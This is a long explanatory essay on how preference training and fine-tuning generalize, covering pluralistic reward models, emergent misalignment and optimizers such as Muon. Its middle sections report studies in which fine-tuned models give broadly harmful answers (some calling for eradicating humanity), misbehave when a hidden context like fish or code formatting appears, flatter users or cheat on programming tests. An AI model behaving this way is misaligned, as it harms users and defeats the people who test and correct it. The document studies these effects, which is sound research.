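To do better than a cautious compromise, developers need information about individuals or groups. One comparison from each person isn't enough even to estimate the mix of tastes. If patients split evenly between two drafts, they might all be indifferent or form two camps with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per person can identify the mix under mild conditions. But if developers estimate that a fifth of patients dislike the word, they still don't know which patients those are.

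*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to fit a reward model to one person using very little data from that person. For each of 550,000 comparisons from many sources, Luo and colleagues take the difference between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction serves as a small reward model. To adapt to a new user, they give more weight to the directions that best predict that user's choices.

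On a test of traits such as humour and scientific rigour, five comparisons were enough to raise average accuracy from 71 to 90 percent with a two-billion-parameter model and from 84 to 93 percent with a larger one. The gains were smaller on a second test, which used fifteen comparisons. With only three comparisons, the results were unstable.

The smaller model reached 85 percent even when randomly chosen directions replaced the principal components, so having many directions to weight accounted for much of its gain. The "users" were categories in a benchmark, each with one consistent taste, and real patients would be less consistent.

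The method keeps only the first hundred of 2,048 or more directions, since accuracy hardly improved beyond that, and most of the best-performing directions were among the first forty. These directions capture common differences between responses. A taste for humour is kept because humour distinguishes many pairs of responses. The choice of one word in letters about serious illness accounts for very little of the variation, so it would probably not have its own direction. Each user also makes only a few comparisons, so a rare difference may not appear in any of them. If drafts differ in their use of "battle" in one comparison out of fifty, five random comparisons have a 90 percent chance of missing the issue, and fifteen have a 74 percent chance.

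Another approach pools data by group. In an earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, developers train a separate reward model for each group and then train the language model to satisfy whichever group is worst off, but a small group has too few comparisons to train a good reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) instead learn a short list of traits from everyone's comparisons and use each group's own data only to decide how to weight each trait. No one person has to supply many comparisons, but the developer has to know or estimate each rater's group.

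They tested both methods on simulated groups. In the first task, a model completed film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority also wanted short reviews but cared most that they were positive. In the second, a model solved school mathematics problems. The majority wanted brief solutions, and the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table shows how often the minority's scoring rule scored each method's response higher than the response of a model trained on both groups' true scores. 50 percent would mean the two were equally good.

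| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 25% | 26% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 28% | 32% | 11% | 29% |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 31% | 25% |
| 20% | 24% | 31% | 32% | 23% |

Shared traits helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority made up 15 percent of the data. But the results are erratic. MaxMin did worse with a 5 percent minority than with a 1 percent one, probably because of chance or unstable training. In the film task, the minority's score also includes brevity, which the majority wanted too, so a higher score doesn't show how much the model learned about the minority's own taste for positive reviews.

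With few traits, this method has much the same limit as principal component analysis. It can learn that a small group puts unusual weight on a trait that many people care about to some degree. But it may miss a trait that only a handful of raters care about, because that trait barely affects the total loss.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should routinely adapt models to individuals. Some methods she surveys learn a numerical profile or a small set of extra parameters from each user's past interactions. Others train a model in advance to adapt from a few examples. The simplest put the user's stated preferences into the prompt.

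A stated preference can be as short as one sentence. If a patient tells the clinic that she dislikes the word "battle", the assistant can read this in a note in her record, even if no other patient shares the preference. The preference doesn't have to match a common trait, and the assistant needs no further training as long as it follows the note. Gârbacea cautions that prompts guide surface behaviour better than they change how a model reasons, and that long histories have to be summarized, which loses detail. Avoiding one word is surface behaviour, so a prompt should work well. But the patient has to know what she wants and think to mention it.

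### When averaging is the better choice

Averaging and amplification are useful when disagreement is only noise. If 60 percent of raters pick the better letter and the others click carelessly, the clinic wants the better letter every time, not 60 percent of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by their average value if people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every response. The three drafts in the table break this condition, because people disagree far more about the "battle" draft than about the plain one.

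Real datasets contain a lot of noise. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent disagreement rate between raters in the dataset they used for their chat experiments, and they cite earlier work that attributes much of this disagreement to chance. They suggest this noise is one reason that matching people's preferences exactly lowered quality. A 60 to 40 split can come from careless clicks or from two groups with different tastes, so a developer can't tell from the split alone whether amplification will remove errors or people's values. Asking the same raters again would help, since a person with a settled taste should usually make the same choice twice.

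Averaging also preserves what everyone agrees on. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if people with different goals all prefer one option to another, a reward model trained on their pooled choices keeps that order, given unlimited data. If all the clinic's raters consistently marked down emails to a shared account that had a diagnosis in the subject line, their disagreements about tone would not reverse that preference.

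This guarantee depends on a reward model that can score each response freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that it can fail if the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights must then fit every comparison, and the best overall fit may reverse a unanimous preference because other comparisons influence the weights more. A narrow rule could be lost this way even though nobody disagrees with it.

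Some preferences should not be followed. A method that fully weighted preferences by their intensity would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. It would also reward exaggeration. Gârbacea accepts limits on personalization for related reasons, including the risks of manipulation and of models that only confirm what a user already believes. She proposes adapting to individuals within safety rules that apply to everyone. A patient could then have the word "battle" removed from her letters, but could not have another patient's results sent to her.

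## Broad and narrow lessons in fine-tuned language models

The clinic's rule is to leave the diagnosis out of the subject line, but only for shared accounts. An assistant could miss the rule altogether, or it could learn to leave the diagnosis out and apply that correction to everyone. Kernel theory can't easily predict which will happen in a large language model. Researchers have instead trained language models on narrow lessons and measured how far those lessons spread.

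### From bad medical advice to bad behaviour in general

The best-studied lessons are harmful ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some answers called for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and many other narrow datasets.

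In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn such a general lesson from narrow data, a result that surveyed experts had failed to predict. In the team's early experiments, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions.

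Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the model's bad behavior to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. At a dilution of one to twelve, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also rarely gave bad medical advice (less than 5 percent of the time).

To teach only the narrow lesson, the team had to penalize changes elsewhere. They had GPT-4o write parallel questions and answers on other subjects, such as finance, and trained the model to minimize

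loss on bad medical advice + penalty strength × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So it could learn the narrow lesson, although ordinary training had led it to the general one. A weaker penalty could hide the general lesson without removing it. Some models passed the general test but became misaligned when the team scaled up the parameter changes from training.

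### Why training prefers the general lesson

The team compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the model's internal state, a small adapter and a larger one. An adapter is a set of extra parameters trained while the model's original ones stay fixed.

An efficient solution reaches a low loss with a small change to the model. The team scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical training data at every size. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solutions' lowest. To measure stability, the team mixed noise into each solution:

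perturbed solution = √(1 − ε²) · original solution + ε · noise at right angles to it

At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. When the team removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and kept training them on bad medical advice, the models became generally misaligned.

The difference in loss is weak evidence by itself, because the narrow solution had to satisfy an extra demand, which usually worsens performance on the original task. The return to general misalignment is stronger evidence, because once the penalty was removed, the narrow model had the same training objective as the general one and did not stay narrow. The team also got narrow lessons by repeating a handful of examples many times, or by training an adapter in one of a few later layers, but those models gave bad medical advice much less reliably.

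One possible explanation is that a condition costs loss whenever the model is unsure whether it applies. The general lesson is "give bad advice", and the narrow one is "give bad advice if the question is medical". A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental. Suppose a model with the narrow rule gives the bad answer with probability q, its confidence that the question is medical. Its loss on that example is then

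−ln(q)

The loss is 0.05 when the model is 95 percent confident in the target answer, and 4.6 when it is 1 percent confident. If the model is 99.9 percent confident on 99 questions and 1 percent confident on the hundredth, the average loss is 0.047, nearly all of it from the last question. A model that gives bad advice unconditionally avoids this loss. Dropping the condition adds no loss elsewhere, because good advice is never the target answer in the training data.

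This is still a hypothesis, and the team had yet to test its prediction that a narrowly trained model will be less confident in its bad advice on questions that are less clearly medical. It also explains only part of the effect, because a model could avoid nearly all the loss by treating anything vaguely medical as medical, which would not make it hostile in a conversation about history. Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution has more influence than the narrow one on the kind of text the model saw in pretraining, which may be another reason. The model may already have had a concept of behaving badly, but needed to build one of behaving badly only about medicine.

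### A correction that should hold in one context

The clinic could cause the same problem with good intentions. Suppose it notices the mistake with shared accounts and fine-tunes the assistant on a special set of letters, all of them to patients who share an account. In the earlier formula for the rule, −1 − s − d − s·d, s is +1 for a shared account and d is +1 for a subject line that names the diagnosis. In the special set s is always +1, so the formula becomes

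effect on the score = −2 − 2d

In these letters, the main effect of naming the diagnosis cannot be distinguished from its interaction with shared accounts. A four-point penalty for naming the diagnosis fits perfectly whether it applies only to shared accounts or to every patient. If the assistant sometimes overlooks the field that marks a shared account, the general penalty fits better. The assistant might even become evasive about diagnoses in the body of the letter, where patients need them.

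This failure differs from the one that a small eigenvalue causes. The assistant may never learn the correction if letters to shared accounts are only a fiftieth of the training data. If all the letters are to shared accounts, it may learn the correction easily but lose the condition that it applies only to those accounts. The clinic needs training letters to both shared accounts and private accounts for which naming the diagnosis is acceptable.

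Contrasting examples help, though the condition a model learns from them can be too loose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of recipes in which only the fish dishes were harmful. The models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a question mentioned fish or the sea, they sometimes misbehaved in ways unrelated to recipes. Models trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations looked almost entirely harmless on standard questions, but misbehaved when asked to format their answers like code. These results are more encouraging about mixing than the medical experiments were, possibly because the models and data differed. They also mean that the clinic should test its assistant on cases close to the boundary of the rule, such as a patient whose daughter sometimes checks her email.

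Harmless behaviours also spread beyond the context in which they were trained. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and cheating on programming tests. The goblin behaviour is based on a real case in which OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors under instructions to act as a nerdy character, and its chatbot began to mention goblins in other conversations. Zhao and colleagues trained each model under one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and then checked whether the behaviour appeared under the other prompts.

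The lesson spread furthest when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its usual one. The correlation between a prompt's distance from that state and the narrowness of the lesson was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins in 56 percent of answers, compared with 39 percent under other prompts. A KL penalty that kept the model's behaviour unchanged when it had no system prompt reduced the rate under other prompts to 4.5 percent, while the rate under the assistant prompt rose to 61 percent. The penalty therefore works for harmless lessons too, even under prompts it did not directly cover. But a system prompt is a much more obvious signal of context than one field in a patient's record.

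Some lessons stay narrow without any penalty. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on well-behaved examples made them behave worse in one closely related domain. Their behaviour in other domains and on general alignment tests hardly changed, so a developer who ran only the general tests would probably have missed the problem.

### The dispute over emergent misalignment

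Researchers still disagree about why some lessons spread and others don't. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalization and that developers can predict it before training. For 822 prompts from real users, they measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of each prompt and its average representation of the training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

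A kernel would produce the same pattern, because it extends a lesson to inputs the learner treats as similar. But part of the correlation may arise because, for three of the four training datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code data showed no strong link between closeness and open-endedness.

Li and colleagues also found that the form of the data matters as well as its content. When they rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the meaning, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 percent on average. This is evidence against the idea that narrow harmful data simply teach a model to "be bad", since the rewritten data were just as harmful.

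The two teams disagree most directly about what the models have in common. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets develop the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets of similar form. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Both findings can be right if the general lesson covers a broad family of advice-like conversations and insecure code teaches a different lesson.

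In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage produced emergent misalignment, as expected. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again.

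The difference in length therefore explains the recovery from misalignment better than it explains the misalignment itself. Rao and colleagues reproduced the original misalignment and say explicitly that their results do not mean it is absent. They argue that its strength and permanence depend on superficial properties of the data, which fits the findings on format. They used a single model and mainly one dataset. If all the clinic's corrected letters are also longer, the assistant's later behaviour may reflect their length and provide little evidence about the effect of the correction.

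The evidence on how training proceeds is mixed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that general misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. The researchers varied the schedule of step sizes to look for a run that fit the data equally well but behaved better in general. None did so by a meaningful margin. On 320 test questions, no run with a lower training loss scored more than about two points out of 100 better than a run with a higher one. This supports the claim that ordinary training rarely finds the narrow solution by chance, though the test covered only one model and one dataset.

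After fine-tuning, the model still gave harmless answers to some questions but badly misaligned answers to others. Its internal representations of the questions before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of this variation. Training on the lowest-rated chemistry answers from Stack Overflow caused broad misalignment, but, more surprisingly, training on the highest-rated ones caused some too. Fine-tuning may therefore erode earlier safety training regardless of what the new data contains, in which case some of the measured misalignment does not come from the model generalizing a lesson in that data.

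Domingues and colleagues tested for this with a new benchmark, applied to eight models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on harmless answers to the same prompts, and these models showed almost no increase in misalignment. The team excluded test questions from the training domain and measured loss of ability separately. Together, these controls are strong evidence that the harmful answers had a real effect. But two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which of eight behaviours had changed, such as deception, discrimination or flattery. A single rate can therefore make a lesson look more general than it is. Earlier rates are also unreliable, because the same answers give quite different rates under different judges and thresholds, according to work by Gupta and colleagues that Domingues and colleagues cite.

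### The head and tail of a preference update

All these experiments judge a lesson's breadth by the model's answers. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, looked at the change in the parameters themselves. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, or matrix. Preference training adds an update to that matrix, and any such update is a sum of simple parts. For an input x,

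change in the layer's output = sum over parts of σ · (v · x) · u

Each part responds to one direction v in the input and adds one direction u to the output. The part's singular value, σ, measures its strength. In adapters with up to 64 parts per matrix, Zhang, Jin and colleagues called the 16 strongest the head and the rest the tail.

In all 12 combinations of model, method and data examined, a few parts of the update grew much stronger than the others during training. In the most closely studied run, the largest singular value rose from 0.0014 to 0.017. The weaker parts together remained substantial, however. A measure of how many parts share the update, which could be at most 64, fell only from 43.6 to 42.0.

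The researchers trained adapters on problems with checkable answers, then loaded the head or the tail alone. In a run that favoured quick, direct solutions, the whole update raised accuracy on familiar kinds of problem from 16 to 23 percent. The tail alone left accuracy at 16 percent, and the head alone reduced it to less than 1 percent. In a second run, which favoured step-by-step solutions, the head alone scored 3 percent on familiar problems but 18 percent on unfamiliar ones, twice the original model's score. The head therefore accounts for most of the change in behaviour, but without the tail that change can be for the worse.

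Swapping the portions between runs shows more clearly what the tail contributes. Zhang, Jin and colleagues combined the head from the direct run with the tail from the step-by-step run. Across six tests, the result differed by an average of 3 percentage points from the direct run's head alone and 18 from the complete direct run. The head alone differed from the complete run by 20 points, so adding the other run's tail brought it only 2 points closer. They take this as evidence that the head sets a run's overall style. It also suggests that each tail holds adjustments that work only with its own head.

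They then restricted the update during training, keeping only the head or only the tail after every step. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Training | Direct run, familiar | Direct run, unfamiliar | Step-by-step run, familiar | Step-by-step run, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 6.8% | 13.9% | 6.8% |
| Whole update | 27.8% | 11.5% | 32.5% | 6.6% |
| Head only | 16.3% | 1.0% | 19.8% | 2.3% |
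| Tail only | 13.9% | 6.8% | 13.9% | 6.8% |

Training with the head alone slightly improved performance on familiar problems but reduced it below the untrained model's on unfamiliar ones. This is consistent with the tail carrying the finer adjustments that let a lesson work outside its training data. The last row is less informative than it looks. Its scores are identical to the untrained model's, probably because deleting the 16 strongest parts after every step removed nearly everything the model had just learned.

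A kernel eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs across many inputs, whereas a singular direction describes how one matrix has changed, so the head is not the same as the components with large eigenvalues, nor the tail the same as the fine corrections. If v detects a shared account and u makes the model less likely to name the diagnosis, one strong part in the head could carry the clinic's narrow rule, while a broad wish for clear writing could be spread over hundreds of weak parts in many layers. Zhang, Jin and colleagues suggest that lessons common to many examples build up in the head while conditional ones stay in the tail. This is plausible, but they did not sort any lessons by breadth to check it.

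### The stage at which models acquire values

A lesson's breadth may also depend on the stage of training that teaches it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then through preference training. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and the researchers tracked how the probability of each stance changed.

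Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early in training, often by a large amount. On immigration, the probability of a neutral answer from the smaller Llama model rose by 0.38 when it was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the probability of a neutral answer hardly increased, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was assembled to teach opinions, but the models picked up the stances in their examples. Of the relevant answers, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive.

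Preference training on two standard datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which is fair for most of their results, but one method, SimPO, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually express similar values and differ in style or length. The Bradley-Terry formula also predicts small changes from such data.

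To check this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimization raised support on immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answer was preferred. When the opposing answer was preferred, the model moved only partway toward opposition, because it had started out supportive. SimPO raised support by 0.15. Proximal policy optimization, which trains a separate reward model first, left the stances almost unchanged, probably because of its KL penalty. A weaker penalty allowed more movement. The order of the stages therefore matters less than whether the data contain a contrast in values and how strongly the method limits movement from the model's starting point.

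These values are broad stances that a model can express in almost any conversation on the topic. The subject-line rule is far narrower, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't test anything like it. Still, if the clinic's example letters never deal with shared accounts and its raters compare drafts that handle shared accounts the same way, the model won't learn the rule from either stage.

### Contrast and breadth

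When training data lacks contrasting examples, supervised fine-tuning can teach a correction too broadly, while preference training can fail to teach it. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates whatever its examples have in common, and if nothing in the data shows where a lesson stops applying, the model may apply it far beyond that point. Preference training compares two answers, and whatever they have in common has no effect.

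This complicates the idea that training keeps the broad parts of what people want and drops the fine ones. In the medical experiments, the model supplied a broad lesson that was not in the data, presumably from concepts it had learned in pretraining, because the broad lesson was an easier way to fit narrow examples. The effect of a narrow correction may therefore depend on which broader concept the model connects it with. For the subject-line rule, "protect this patient's privacy" would be a much better concept than "avoid mentioning diagnoses".

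None of the studies here combined a wanted correction, a broad preference and a systematic error in the same feedback and measured each separately. The emergent-misalignment experiments mostly used data in which every example taught the harmful lesson, and the study of updates used puzzles. To test this directly, researchers could use feedback in which one comparison in a hundred teaches something like the clinic's rule, while the ratings also favour long letters. Throughout training, they would test the model with three sets of new letters: letters to shared accounts, letters to private accounts, and letters that differ only in length.

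## What changes the order of learning

The result of such a test would depend on which pretrained model, optimizer, network architecture, examples, and labels the developers choose. Each of these choices can raise or lower the eigenvalue of a narrow component.

In the earlier three-component example, the third component was a correction of size 0.2 with an eigenvalue of 0.01, and the raters' random error in it had a typical size of 0.4. A model that trained until t = 10 retained a tenth of the correction. If the developers raise the eigenvalue to 0.1, the model retains 0.63 of the correction but also 0.63 of the random error, and the expected squared error in this component doubles from 0.034 to 0.069. This increase in the eigenvalue lowers the expected squared error only if the typical size of the random error is below about 0.26.

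### What pretraining makes easy

The fixed-kernel formula leaves out one effect of pretraining. In a network that learns features, the kernel changes during training, and a component grows faster once the network has some of it. The simplest case is a linear network with two layers. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, restate a result that Saxe and colleagues derived in 2014. Write θ for the amount of a component in the model and λ for its amount in the feedback. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and the two layers start out matched, then

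rate of change of θ = θ · (λ − θ)

The second factor is the gap that remains, as with a fixed kernel. The first arises because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights, so a component that is almost absent from both layers hardly grows at all. Starting from a small amount θ₀, the model has learned half of the component after

t = ln(λ/θ₀ − 1) / λ

From a start of 0.001, a component of size 1 takes 6.9 units of time to learn, and a component of size 0.1 takes 46. In this network, a component's small size slows its learning, which isn't true of a fixed kernel. If the smaller component starts at 0.01 instead of 0.001, its learning time falls from 46 units to 22.

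A correction that people find subtle may therefore be easy to learn for a model that already has part of the concept. The clinic's assistant has probably read about medical privacy and family email accounts. If it learned a usable distinction between shared and private accounts during pretraining, fine-tuning only has to attach a penalty to it.

Whether the model keeps the two kinds of case apart internally also matters. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on two conflicting tasks. Each input showed four short strings with answers and then a fifth string without one. The answer was always the first symbol of the string in some inputs and always the last in others, so the model had to infer the rule from the examples. One group of models saw the two tasks equally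 often throughout. The other began with 90 percent of one task and moved gradually to an even mix.

All 100 models in the uneven group learned to answer new inputs, compared with 22 of the 100 in the even group. Most of the other 78 seem to have memorized their training data. Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Models from the uneven group refused the right task and rarely the wrong one, while models from the even group often refused both, especially early in fine-tuning.

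The cause appears to be the models' internal structure. When the researchers disabled the second attention layer in models from the uneven group, accuracy fell to 2 percent on one task and stayed at 99 percent on the other. In the even group, accuracy fell to about half on both tasks. These models had handled both tasks through the same pathway, so training on one also affected the other. An assistant that handled shared and private accounts through one pathway could make the same mistake and drop the diagnosis from every subject line.

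A second experiment used invented sentences with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Some models' training data had few rule-breaking sentences at first and many later, while other models' data had a constant share. After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, both groups almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely. But when a prompt named Bob and asked for the job, the group with the constant share gave more probability to wrong answers. The clinic would therefore learn more by testing its assistant on letters that trigger the rule than by reading a random sample.

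These models had a few layers and were trained on artificial tasks. Few organisations that fine-tune a language model can choose the order of its pretraining data, so in practice the clinic would choose between existing models.

### An optimizer that evens out the update

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam, the usual choice for language models for about a decade, rescales each parameter's gradient descent step according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. The developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 train with variants of Muon, according to *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

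Like the updates in the study of heads and tails, the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of parts, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ:

gradient = sum over parts of σ · u · vᵀ

Muon keeps the directions and sets every strength to 1:

change in the weights = −step size × sum over parts of u · vᵀ

Under gradient descent, a part of the gradient with a strength of 100 moves the weights a hundred times as far as a part with a strength of 1, whereas under Muon both parts move them equally far. In practice, Muon equalizes the parts of a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and uses a fast approximation because an exact decomposition at every step would be too slow.

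Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, worked out what this does to rare cases. They studied spectral descent, which is Muon with exact decomposition and no momentum, in a linear model that sorts inputs into classes. If a class has frequency p, its typical input has length μ, and individual inputs scatter around it with variance σ_x² in every direction, then gradient descent fits that class at the rate

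μ² · p + σ_x²

This is the eigenvalue for that class. If the scatter is small, a class that is fifty times rarer takes about fifty times as long to learn. Under spectral descent, the weight for every class grows at the same constant speed until it reaches its final value. Both methods end at the same solution, so the advantage for rare classes exists only during training.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested the idea on a language model with 160 million parameters, trained to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few of these people appeared very often in the data, and most appeared rarely. Every optimizer did well on the people who appeared often. On the rare ones, gradient descent did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon learned faster and reached higher accuracy than Adam.

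They also applied Muon to some parts of a model and Adam to the rest. After 10,000 steps on ordinary web text, the loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for the parts thought to store facts gave 3.59, nearly the whole gain, while using it only for the parts that control which words attend to which gave 3.89. In a simplified model of fact storage, they proved that Muon learns rare and common facts almost equally well, while Adam's performance on rare facts depends on how the model represents them.

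Random sampling can take much of this advantage away. A developer computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, and if no example in the batch concerns the rule, the gradient contains no part for it to enlarge. Chen and colleagues find an exact threshold for a model with two tasks and no momentum. Learning stays balanced if the batch is larger than

ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p))

where p is the frequency of the rarer task. At that size, half of all batches contain the rare task. For one case in a hundred, the threshold is 69 examples. With smaller batches, the common task pulls steadily ahead. Momentum helps because it carries information over from earlier batches. At a common setting of 0.9, it reduces sampling noise as much as a batch 19 times larger would, though the average then lags behind the current gradient.

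Noise in the gradient also weakens the effect. Suppose an optimizer uses only the sign of a signal plus noise, and the noise has a typical size of 1. A signal of 0.1 gives a positive result 54 percent of the time, for an average sign of +0.08, and a signal of 0.2 gives one 58 percent of the time, for an average of +0.16. The stronger signal again counts for twice as much. Jacobs and Burkholz show that small batches have this effect on Muon, which then learns strong components before weak ones, much as gradient descent does. In their experiments with image and language models, smaller batches also led to simpler internal representations.

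Chen and colleagues find an intermediate result for noisy labels. Under simplifying assumptions, and close to the best fit, Muon learns a task at a rate proportional to the square root of its frequency, while gradient descent learns it at a rate proportional to its frequency. With Muon, a task a hundred times rarer would then take ten times as long to learn, instead of a hundred times as long. This would greatly reduce the delay in learning the clinic's rule, but the model would still learn the preference for length first.

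### Whether errors speed up too

The Muon optimizer receives no label that distinguishes rare facts from rare mistakes. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) mixed ordinary text with sequences of randomly shuffled words. A model can predict the next word in a shuffled sequence only by memorizing the sequence. The table shows how often the model trained with each optimizer predicted the next word correctly on its training data.

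| Optimizer | Ordinary text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | 90.1% | 55.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 93.4% | 32.9% |

All three models learned ordinary text first, but the Muon model began to memorize the shuffled text much earlier than the other two. It also had the lowest training loss, so a developer who watched only the loss would have preferred it. In this experiment, the optimizer that speeds up the learning of rare facts also sped up the memorization of random errors, and it learned the ordinary text slightly less well.

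The effect of a systematic error depends on whether its signal is stronger or weaker than that of the intended lesson. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that gave away the answer, so a network could learn either the digit's shape or the shortcut. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on the shape for longer, while Muon learned the shortcut early. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent relied on the shortcut, and Muon did better because it learned the shape as well as the shortcut.

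Vasudeva and colleagues had found only the second pattern. In their images, 99 percent of the examples of each digit had the same colour, and colour accounted for most of the variation. Models trained with Muon recognized digits in an unusual colour better than models trained with two other optimizers, mostly early in training. The two studies' results are consistent if evening out the update helps the model learn whatever signal is weak. In the clinic's ratings, the preference for longer letters is strong and the subject-line rule is weak, so Muon should narrow the gap between how quickly the model learns them. Muon would also speed up the learning of any weak habit the raters share, such as a slight liking for one kind of greeting.

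How the noise is arranged also matters. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, studied inputs that combine a signal shared by the class with a mark unique to each example, which a classifier can use to memorize a wrong label. In one simulation, each label had a 45 percent chance of being wrong. When all the marks shared a direction, spectral descent classified new cases almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than guessing. When the marks pointed in many directions, gradient descent did much better. Marks that share a direction form one part of the gradient, and spectral descent limits that part to the same size as the signal. Scattered marks form many parts, and spectral descent gives each one as large an update as the signal. Careless clicks on unrelated letters are probably closer to the scattered case.

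Braun and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, a single step of spectral descent can fit every wrong label and still generalize well, while further training makes the classifier worse. Stopping early can therefore help even after the model has memorized all the wrong labels.

A correction is useful only if the model applies it to new cases, and Muon may be weaker at that. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of +1, +2, +3, −1 and −3. The model trained with gradient descent could then count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but the model trained with Muon could not, apparently because it had learned each step size separately. However, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that models trained with Muon performed best on damaged images and text. That result concerns errors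 in the inputs, whereas the clinic's problem is errors in the labels.

Changing the optimizer for fine-tuning can also make a model forget more. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that, for a given amount of new learning, a model forgets least when developers fine-tune all its parameters with the optimizer they used in pretraining. If the clinic's model was pretrained with Adam, switching to Muon could damage the pretrained knowledge of privacy that makes the rule easy to learn.

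### Networks that prefer less simple functions

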